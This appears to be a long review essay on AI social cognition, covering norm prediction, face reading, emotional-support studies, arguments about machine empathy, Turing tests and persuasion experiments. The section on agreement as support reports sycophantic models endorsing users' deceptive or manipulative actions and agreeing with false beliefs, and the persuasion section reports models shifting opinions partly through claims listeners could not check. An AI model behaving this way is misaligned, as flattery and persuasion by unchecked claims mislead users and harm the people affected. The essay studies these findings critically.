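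Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested this ability directly. They combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and belching, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a church and a family dinner, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models then estimated the average rating for each scenario. Strimling and colleagues compared how far each model's estimates were from the averages with how far each person's own ratings were.

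OpenAI's GPT-4.5, tested in May 2025, missed by an average of 0.68 points, closer than any of the 555 participants. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by 0.76 points, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87. Each model did better than at least 98 per cent of the people tested. Participants could give only whole numbers while the models could use decimals, but rounding the models' estimates made little difference. After rounding, Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest-scoring model, still beat 96 per cent of participants.

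A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the models predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of the participants give kissing at the cinema a 2 and the other half give it a 7. The average is 4.5, so a model that answers 4.5 makes no error, while every participant misses by 2.5 points, even those who know that opinion is divided.

Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that someone who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. This is plausible for fighting in church, but less convincing where people disagree, which is where a prediction of the average has the biggest advantage. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest giving people the same prediction task. Until someone does this, the study shows that models predict average American opinion very well, but not that they predict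 it better than a typical American would.

Some of the models' mistakes are odd. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02 and reading in church at 2.73, while people rated them at 7.72 and 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people had hymns and scripture in mind for reading in church, while the model's rating reflected someone reading a novel. The models also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because mumbling is usually a fault and their ratings didn't reflect that it is the most considerate way to talk during a film.

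Different companies' models tended to err in the same direction, which Strimling and colleagues take as a possible sign that some social knowledge is hard to learn from text, but the evidence for a fixed limit is weak. GPT-5 rated reading in church slightly too *high*, and its error for waving to a friend was only about a quarter as large as GPT-4.5's. The study covers only the United States, and a model that predicts American opinion well may do much worse elsewhere.

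### Reading faces

The best-known test of reading faces is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. Test-takers see 36 black-and-white photographs of people's eyes and, for each, choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. A newer multiracial version has 37 colour photographs.

In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on both versions in February 2025 and compared its scores with existing human results. GPT-4o scored 90 per cent on the original, compared with an average of 71 per cent among 17,680 people. On the multiracial version it scored 83 per cent, compared with an average of 62 per cent among 9,295 people.

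Akben and colleagues also drew random groups of 5 to 90 people and took the most popular answer in each group, then did the same with repeated runs of GPT-4o. The human groups beat the GPT-4o groups because people's mistakes vary and partly cancel out, while GPT-4o tends to repeat its own. But the answer key probably helped the human groups too. The original photographs came from magazines, so nobody knows what the people in them were feeling. The test's developers instead relied on judges agreeing about the best word, which gives an advantage to the majority answer from a group of people.

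*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o did better than people on upright faces but worse on inverted ones, across two versions of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. On the original version, inverting the photographs lowered people's accuracy by about 15 per cent and GPT-4o's by more than 50 per cent.

On the inverted multiracial test, GPT-4o scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which means that something was steering it towards wrong answers. When people misjudged a threatening face, they tended to call it angry, whether it was upright or inverted. GPT-4o made the same mistake with upright faces, but it systematically called inverted ones scared, which was the mistake people made least often.

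Memorised answers can't explain GPT-4o's success on the upright multiracial faces, because that test came out in April 2024 and the model's training data ended in October 2023. GPT-4o can therefore judge upright faces from photographs, but it seems to use the information in a face differently from people. It was also more accurate with White faces than with others, a difference that Strachan and colleagues did not find in people. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) reported the same contrast between upright and inverted faces in the journal version of the study, published in August 2026.

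Testing a system on upside-down faces seems fair, even though OpenAI warns that its models have trouble with rotated images, because people sometimes need to read such faces. A nurse standing at the head of a bed sees her patient's face upside down and still needs to tell whether he is frightened or angry.

### Portraits by Velázquez

In a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, Márquez-Pedregal, Pantaleón-Menéndez and Delgado Ben Mohatar used whole faces and a new set of questions. They showed eight pictures to 230 people and to ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Three of the pictures were portraits by Diego Velázquez and five were photographs, including ones of Dwight Eisenhower and Pablo Picasso, according to Francisco de Vitoria University, where the experiment took place. Each picture came with a choice between two answers, such as trust or threat, regret or satisfaction,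 and revenge or forgiveness.

Márquez-Pedregal and colleagues measured how much each model's answers differed from the human answers and grouped the most similar ones. ChatGPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were close to people and to one another. Mistral partly overlapped with them, and Claude differed more, especially in its judgements of trust and threat.

These results measure only agreement, because nobody can check whether a man Velázquez painted four centuries ago was feeling regret. Claude's answers were unusual, but the study can't show that they were wrong. Ratings of how trustworthy a face looks also measure only agreement. *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that psychologist Robin Kramer found ChatGPT's ratings generally close to the average human impression. But those impressions can be wrong, since many liars look trustworthy,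 and a model that matches them may also reproduce human prejudices.

The test also had only eight questions, each with two possible answers, so someone who tossed a coin for each would agree with the majority on at least six about one time in seven. The participants were all aged 19 to 28 and had the same cultural and linguistic background, so they don't represent adults in general. The researchers chose new questions to prevent the models from having seen the test in training, but some of the faces are famous. A model that recognises Eisenhower could answer using text about him in its training data, without judging his expression.

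One way around the lack of a true answer is to ask the person in the picture what they were feeling. Developers of emotional intelligence tests tried a version of this but gave it up, partly because some people report unusual feelings, which a good friend would still need to notice.

### Three-second videos

As Santavirta (2024) points out, much of human social cognition depends on what we see and hear. In a study published in 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested how well more than 350 image, video and language models could predict people's ratings of three-second videos of everyday scenes. People rated what was happening in each video, including whether those in it were interacting.

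The models failed to match the human judgements. The language models predicted the social ratings better than the image and video models did, but they worked from captions in which people had already described what they saw, as in a story that includes the words "she frowned".

*Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) proposes and tests the explanation that people rely on the position of bodies in three-dimensional space, and that most vision models lack this information. For example, two strangers waiting at a bus stop and two friends chatting there may look much the same to a system that mainly recognises objects and places, but people can tell the difference from where the two are looking and how their bodies are positioned. The paper concludes that fairly simple three-dimensional features of body position help both people and machines to understand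 a scene.

Other evidence is more favourable to machines. Dolan (2025), in *AI vision*, describes a study in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, judged social interactions in images and short videos much as people did. The two results may be compatible, because many of the Johns Hopkins models were trained for narrower visual tasks, such as recognising objects or actions, while GPT-4V had also learned from a large amount of writing about people. If this explains the difference, the Johns Hopkins result shows a weakness in a common way of building vision models and is weaker evidence about the assistants people use.

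Nobody seems to have repeated the Johns Hopkins comparison with the leading video models of 2026, so it is still unclear whether they have closed the gap. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) uses data on human behaviour to bring video models closer to the way people see social scenes. Success with this method would show that training can narrow the gap, but not how well a general-purpose assistant does without such training.

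A better test would show new clips to current models and a representative sample of adults, and ask both to predict how other people would rate the clips. A model might do worse than the group's combined judgement but better than the typical person, and comparisons with group averages alone can't show whether it does.

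## Whether empathy can be had without feeling

People may call a nurse empathetic because she understood a patient's fear, because it moved her, or because she wanted to help him. Psychologists treat these as separate abilities, and a machine might have some of them without the others.

### Three kinds of empathy

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* distinguishes three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, and emotional intelligence tests come close to measuring it. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to the other person's feeling and in keeping with it. Motivational empathy, or empathic concern, is caring about the other person's good and being ready to act for it.

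Most people have all three to some degree, but each can occur more or less alone. A fraudster who preys on widows may know exactly how lonely his victim is and which compliment will win her over, without sharing her loneliness or wishing her well. A train passenger might hear a stranger sobbing into her phone in a language he doesn't speak, feel miserable himself, and move to another carriage to get away, without understanding her distress or trying to help. And a carer may feel nothing for a bad-tempered old man and find him impossible to read, but still turn him every two hours through the night to prevent bedsores.

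The carer also shows that concern can be either a feeling or a settled aim, since she has only the aim. A machine that felt nothing might likewise have a settled aim of doing someone good.

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that what an AI system needs to be empathic depends on which of these capabilities is meant. Passing an emotional intelligence test doesn't require comforting anyone, so other experiments have directly tested the ability to comfort people.

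### What makes a message comforting

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies by researchers at Manchester and Durham, with 1,233 participants. The researchers compared people's messages of support in everyday situations, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to a messy shared house, with messages from ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these three, which date from 2024.

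In CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person*, two of the researchers, Sarah Walker and Belén López-Pérez, describe one of the experiments, in which 390 people imagined situations involving anger, sadness or fear and read a message without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They rated the models' messages as more supportive than the human ones for anger and fear, but not reliably different for sadness. In the fear situation, the models' messages made people calmer than the human ones did but didn't reduce their fear any more.

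The preprint *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On* concludes that the models' advantage over people seems to be limited to practical tactics. Specific, realistic suggestions, such as a breathing exercise or a manageable next step, made messages more helpful, whoever wrote them. When people's messages contained comparable suggestions, readers found them just as supportive as the models'. The models also readily acknowledged people's feelings, but adding or removing such acknowledgement made no difference to how helpful the messages were.

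The models probably did better because they gave more useful advice, which requires some grasp of the situation but no feeling. This still counts as doing better than the people in the study, who could have given the same advice but often didn't. It also suggests that the advantage is fairly shallow, since people can copy it. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* offers the related explanation that models have learned a template for expressing empathy that people like, and that the models use it consistently.

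Other comparisons mostly favour the models too. Walker and López-Pérez cite a review of 23 studies in which people tended to rate AI messages as more empathic than human ones. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a study in which health professionals compared chatbot and physician replies to 195 questions that patients had asked online. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6 per cent of their evaluations, but its replies were much longer, and the judges weren't the patients. A later review pooled 13 studies and also found that AI was perceived as more empathic, though most of those studies used only text and many relied on judges standing in for patients.

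Most of this research compares models with strangers who write a single message, often about an imagined problem. A friend would know that you always panic before presentations and that the last one went fine. Walker and López-Pérez also point out that a model can't join you on a walk it suggests.

### Recognising good support

A machine that could recognise supportive conversation might also be useful for checking what other machines write. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a group of online workers and three models answered the same 21 questions about the conversations, such as whether the supporter encouraged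 the other person to say more. The models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave similar answers, so the main analysis uses the March 2025 version of Gemini.

The study measures agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Question | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Online workers with experts |
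|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Did the supporter encourage elaboration? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did the supporter give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Did the replies show an understanding of feelings? | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Did the supporter dismiss the other person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with one another as individuals. Gemini also did badly at spotting dismissive replies. This is a serious weakness in a judge of emotional support, because even a fluent reply will hurt someone who has just lost a parent if it brushes the loss aside.

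Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) announced that the models were better than the average person at identifying empathy. The models' judgments were closer to the experts' than the online workers' were, but those workers weren't a representative sample of adults. The experts may not be the right standard either. In one set of conversations, the people seeking support rated the replies themselves. On six of nine questions, the online workers came closer to these ratings than the experts did, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the workers and the support seekers may both simply have been generous. But if the aim is to make people feel understood, their own reports are surely relevant, and a model that closely follows the experts may differ from those reports as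 the experts did.

### The same words from a person or a machine

In most of the experiments on supportive messages, readers didn't know who had written them. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, kept the source of the replies the same and changed what people believed about it. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), they ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. People found AI-generated replies more supportive and caring when they thought a human had written them.

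*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) describes the original study, in which participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some participants that an AI was writing the reply and others that another participant was, but GPT-4 wrote every reply. Those who believed a person had written the reply rated its empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher on average. At that difference, a randomly chosen person from this group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60 per cent of the time.

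Zhao, a student at Stanford, repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and analysed the answers of 272 people. In her main test, the replies averaged 8.5 out of 10 for empathy when people thought they came from an AI and 9.2 when they thought they came from a person, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Both groups found the replies very empathic, and the label made a modest difference.

Labelling replies as AI or human can cancel the AI's advantage in seeming supportive. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study from 2024 in which people generally rated AI replies as more supportive than human ones. When the researchers labelled both kinds of reply accurately, people felt equally heard by the machine and the person. This comparison is more realistic, since people who use a chatbot usually know they are talking to a machine.

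People also tend to choose human empathy over AI empathy. *The AI empathy paradox* describes four studies from 2026, led by Joshua Wenger, in which participants could choose an empathetic reply from a person or from ChatGPT. They chose the person 57 to 62 per cent of the time, a clear but not overwhelming preference. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that the participants nevertheless rated the AI's empathy higher.

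### Prejudice or a fair inference

It can be reasonable to rate identical words of sympathy lower when a machine wrote them, because a message of sympathy is also evidence about its author. When a neighbour writes that she is sorry about your father, you learn that she thought about you and might help if you asked. You learn almost nothing of the kind from the same sentence sent by a funeral company's automatic mailing system. By contrast, a teacher who marked an essay down after learning the pupil's surname would be unfair, because the surname has no bearing on the essay.

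*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that genuine human empathy changes what we expect about closeness and future commitment, and that it does so less when empathy takes little effort or is automated. If this is right, people can reasonably rate sympathy lower because it comes from a machine.

Zhao's results fit this explanation fairly well. She asked separately about understanding, sharing feelings and caring. The label made a clear difference to ratings for sharing feelings and caring, but the difference for understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance. We would expect this if people accept that a machine can understand their problem but doubt that it feels anything or cares. Zhao reports that Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern in their second study but not their first. However, she gives no direct test of whether the three gaps differ from one another,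 so the pattern is only suggestive.

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) also found that people's expectations about AI's capacity for experience are central to how they receive its support. This could support either explanation. People who expect machines to feel nothing may be right, but that expectation may also lead them to overlook helpful advice.

The researchers could tell the two explanations apart by varying the effort behind the human reply, for example by telling some participants that their partner was a paid worker who had sent the same paragraph to a hundred people that day. If readers mainly care about time and commitment, their ratings should fall towards those for AI replies, but if they simply dislike machines, the worker's message should keep most of its advantage.

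Even if the inference is fair, the higher ratings for the "human" replies in these experiments were based on a mistake, because no person had spent time thinking about the participant's problem. A company that gave its chatbot a human name and photograph could comfort its customers through the same mistake.

### The argument that machines cannot empathise

Some writers think the problem goes deeper than how people react. Anat Perry, the psychologist who led the research by Rubin and colleagues, has argued that human empathy matters because it takes effort and people have only so much of it to give. According to *Why care resists coding*, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argue that empathy is a limit in principle for medical AI, so better engineering would not remove it. Their arguments differ, but they can be combined as follows:

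1. Empathy requires feeling something with the other person, or giving them attention that costs something.
2. Machines do neither.
3. So machines cannot empathise.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise's claim about feeling is true of affective empathy by definition, but not of cognitive empathy, as the fraudster shows. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring a machine to feel them too would hold it to a stricter standard than doctors normally have to meet. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* goes further by proposing an alternative to definitions that centre on the empathiser's own emotional experience.

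A defender of the premise could reply that understanding depends on feeling. A doctor who is moved by a patient may notice that he hesitates before saying he's fine at home, while an unmoved doctor misses it and goes on to her next question. This may well be true of doctors, but in this example feeling is a means of noticing, and a machine might notice the hesitation in some other way. Researchers can test whether it does. Many models did poorly on the three-second videos, which suggests that, in 2025 at least, models were still missing a good deal of what people see.

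The claim that empathy requires sacrifice seems weaker. We wouldn't say that a grandmother who has all day free and never tires of listening has less empathy than a busy one. Her grandchildren may learn less from any single afternoon about how much they matter to her, because she gave up nothing to be there. So sacrifice helps the other person judge whether empathy is real, but it doesn't seem to be part of the empathy.

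On the second premise, *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* states that current AI shares in neither joy nor sorrow, and that a reply claiming otherwise is untruthful. There is no good evidence that today's language models feel anything, though whether feeling depends on biology is a separate dispute. The premise is also right that replying requires no sacrifice from the model. The company pays for the electricity and expensive chips, and the model would have answered anyone else just as readily.

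The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its stated one. Current machines probably lack affective empathy, and their sympathy can't show what a friend's does. But they can have cognitive empathy, at least in the sense of identifying what people feel and responding suitably. Whether they can have concern is harder to determine. If concern has to be a feeling, the answer is the same as for affective empathy. If a settled aim is enough, the answer depends on whether a model really aims at the user's good or at something that often resembles it, such as the user's approval.

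### Whether people benefit anyway

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues ask how a machine's expressions of empathy make people feel, and set aside whether the machine has empathy itself. They argue that AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect people, and that it could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls. A crisis volunteer, for example, may find it harder to sympathise with someone whose politics she hates, or with her tenth caller of the night than with her first. That tenth caller might reasonably prefer a patient machine to an exhausted person.

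Some evidence supports this reply. In *Emotional Support through AI*, Hu (2026) had 279 people vent their feelings and receive AI-generated replies. The study led some of them to believe that a human was helping. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. But a study this size would fail about one time in five to detect an effect as large as the one Rubin and colleagues first found. Both groups also vented, so the relief may have come mostly from putting the problem into words rather than from the replies.

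The evidence on longer use is more limited. A Russian-language news report, 24.kg's *Ученые доказали способность ИИ-компаньонов снижать чувство одиночества*, describes five studies of AI companions (chatbots that people use for company) involving 1,447 people in Britain and the United States. Companions reduced loneliness when users perceived them as attentive and sensitive, and were most useful during temporary difficulties such as moving house. The researchers warned that users who become too attached may withdraw from other people, worsening their isolation.

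The University of Sussex's *AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot* reports on feedback from 4,000 users of Wysa, a mental health app. Therapy was more successful for those who felt emotionally close to the chatbot. This doesn't show that closeness caused the improvement, because people who are getting better may grow fond of whatever they are using, and those who gave up early may have left no feedback.

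*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* objects that empathic AI could help each user but harm everyone else. It predicts that people who take their troubles to a machine will stop asking one another for empathy and stop giving it. A study of single conversations can't test this. Researchers would need to follow users for months and also ask their friends, who may notice first that a user has stopped calling.

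### When agreement feels like support

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he shouted at his sister for arriving late to their mother's birthday. The chatbot replies that his anger makes sense and that he deserves people who respect his time. He feels better and gives the reply the highest rating for empathy. But his sister had been at the hospital with her son, and he needed someone to ask why she was late.

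Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery of this kind sycophancy. Training may partly explain it, since rewarding answers human raters like also rewards flattery if the raters enjoy it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Some of the human answers came from an online forum where strangers judge one another's behaviour, and friends might well be gentler.

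Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those given sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Ratings alone would have made the sycophantic model look like the better supporter.

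In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to reply more warmly. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. People also sometimes tell sad friends comforting untruths, but a good friend usually knows when not to, for example when someone with chest pains says it's only stress.

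These results bear on whether models care about the user's good. A carer who consistently aimed to help would be willing to annoy the man by asking about his sister. A model that mainly produces what users approve of will often help him, since people tend to like good advice, but it will fail him when the truth is unwelcome. Most studies of supportive messages can't distinguish the two, because they measure immediate reactions and their stories seldom put the reader at fault. A better test would use conflicts in which the person seeking comfort is partly at fault, compare models with ordinary friends as well as strangers, and ask both people in the conflict a month later how things turned out.

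## Talking, persuading, bargaining and cooperating

A man who wants his neighbour to cut back her hedge may know that she is in a bad mood and that she thinks the hedge is none of his business. Knowing this helps him choose his first sentence, but he then has to respond to whatever she says.

A written test gives everyone the same questions and answer key, but in a conversation each remark changes what the other person says next. No two test-takers face quite the same task, and the result depends partly on who the other person is. The two sides may also want different things, so the other person may have no reason to help the test-taker show tact. Longer conversations also leave more room for mistakes. If a speaker says something suitable 95 per cent of the time, and each remark is independent of the others, the chance of getting through twenty remarks without a mistake is only about 36 per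 cent. People often recover from a mistake with an apology or a joke, so a tester also needs to see what happens afterwards.

Most researchers measure outcomes rather than scoring each remark. They check, for example, whether the other person took the machine for a human, changed their mind or gave money.

### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't pick out the human more often than they would by guessing.

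In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran about a thousand five-minute games with undergraduates in San Diego and paid online participants. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. Because five minutes might be too short, they later ran 396 fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5.

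| System | Persona instruction | Minutes | Games in which interrogators chose it as the human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36 |
| ELIZA | No | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 | 56 |
| ELIZA | No | 15 | 17 |

The persona instruction told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the model was told that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, but not how to do so, and GPT-4.5's success rate halved. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how.

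A score of 50 per cent would mean that interrogators couldn't tell the two apart. At 73 per cent, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person almost three times out of four. This can happen because interrogators could compare the players only with their own ideas of how people and machines write. A real participant who spells carefully and knows a lot may fit their idea of a machine, and some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen found that the reasons people gave were most often about linguistic style, and that interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games.

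GPT-4.5 therefore matched people's expectations of a stranger online better than real strangers did. That takes some skill, but the comparison was uneven because GPT-4.5 was told to act like a slangy introvert and the human players were not. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done equally well with the same instruction.

A newer model may need less help. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the game description that human players received and had it write its own instructions. They ran 36 games in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the model to fail, because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In their final decisions, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human,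 and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes.

With only 36 games, though, the result is also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. Failing to find a difference in a small sample is weak evidence that there isn't one. This is a problem for any test that a machine passes by being indistinguishable from a human, but it doesn't affect GPT-4.5's 73 per cent.

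Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They let interrogators at a New Zealand university take as long as they liked, and 36 of 37 correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Following Turing's original paper, they also ran a game in which a man pretended to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 interrogators got it right. The men were therefore far better impostors than the model.

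Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other models have passed. Their data give this little support, since interrogators who took longer were not reliably more accurate, and GPT-5 passed in fifteen-minute games. The choice of model and its instructions seem more likely to explain the different results. Their model, GPT-4-Turbo, is older and was instructed to write formally, in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Repeating the New Zealand experiment with a current model and a more casual persona would show how much the time limit matters.

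The Turing test also measures a rather specialised skill, passing for human in conversation. A mediator doesn't need to pass for anyone else to settle a dispute between two brothers, and someone who can pass for a local in a five-minute chat may be useless in a family quarrel. To find out whether machines can get things done with people, researchers need to measure something people do for reasons other than passing for someone else.

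### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader across nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

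The table gives the average shift in agreement, compared with people who chatted to a model about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Representative sample of British online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
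| AI models | about 12.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This coaching made no statistically reliable difference. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

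The first row is the most important for the question of the typical person, because its human participants were broadly representative of the country and did the same job on the same platform as the machines. Few comparisons of social ability come this close to a proper human baseline. The AI's effect was more than two and a half times as large as the humans'.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or had an unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

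### Social skill or a flood of facts

The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To remove this advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

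The researchers think the models are more persuasive mainly because they make more factual claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of humans and machines, the average number of claims correlated closely with the average shift in opinion. The number of *accurate* claims correlated less closely, and people mostly could not tell when a persuader said something false.

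Speed and length account for the AI's lead over the best humans, but even when held to human speed and length, it matched champion debaters who had practised for hours. Those debaters shifted opinions by about five points more than the representative sample did, so the slowed-down AI was probably well ahead of the typical person too. Some of that advantage may come from knowing more facts and fitting them into fewer words, which helps in an argument but isn't an especially social skill.

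The number of claims may not fully explain the results either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, so they must have been making fewer than five even with coaching. The restricted AI made more than twice as many in messages of similar length, but was only as persuasive as the debaters. Something that a count of claims misses was apparently helping the debaters, such as choosing the one point that would matter to the person they were talking to.

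The experiment wasn't designed to reveal much about the AI's tact or rapport, because the researchers had told it to persuade by providing information. In most of the human conversations, persuaders said they relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI still did better by six points. So giving information may simply be a better way to change a stranger's mind about policy.

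In the fundraising experiment, people rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They also rated it higher on every other quality they were asked about, so these ratings may partly reflect a good overall impression left by a convincing conversation. The experiment didn't include an AI slowed to human speed, so nobody knows how much of Claude's lead would remain at that speed.

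The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the fourth group received a new offer of £1, neither kind of persuader showed a lasting effect on the group's donations.

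Most importantly, the persuaders were strangers who typed, so the canvassers couldn't use the voice and presence that canvassing normally depends on. A woman deciding whether to vaccinate her baby might learn more from a chatbot but still follow her sister's advice.

### Changing beliefs without talking

You can also change what someone believes without speaking, by arranging what they see. A host planning a surprise party, for example, parks the guests' cars round the corner. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this skill in which factual knowledge and fluent language don't help.

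The player receives a list of beliefs the characters should end up with, then moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms. Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The player can send him into the kitchen while the machine is there, send him out, and then move it. Harder goals involve several beliefs at once, or what one character thinks another believes. A move that achieves one goal may undo another.

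GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as the people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and two older Claude models did worse. The people and the models were all worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. GPT-5's results also varied more than people's did when the same kinds of task were set in different places, such as a hotel, a hospital and a wedding. The underlying problem was the same in each setting, which suggests that GPT-5's average score overstates how reliable its ability is.

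Slater and colleagues included only people who had passed two simple versions of the task, so the human sample wasn't typical, and GPT-5's lead is more impressive as a result. But people dragged objects around a screen while the models issued text commands, and this difference may have lowered either side's scores.

Slater and colleagues also had the models answer ordinary questions about stories in which the same goals had already been met. For false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better at answering than at acting, an example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so models don't always have this gap, at least in this simple world.

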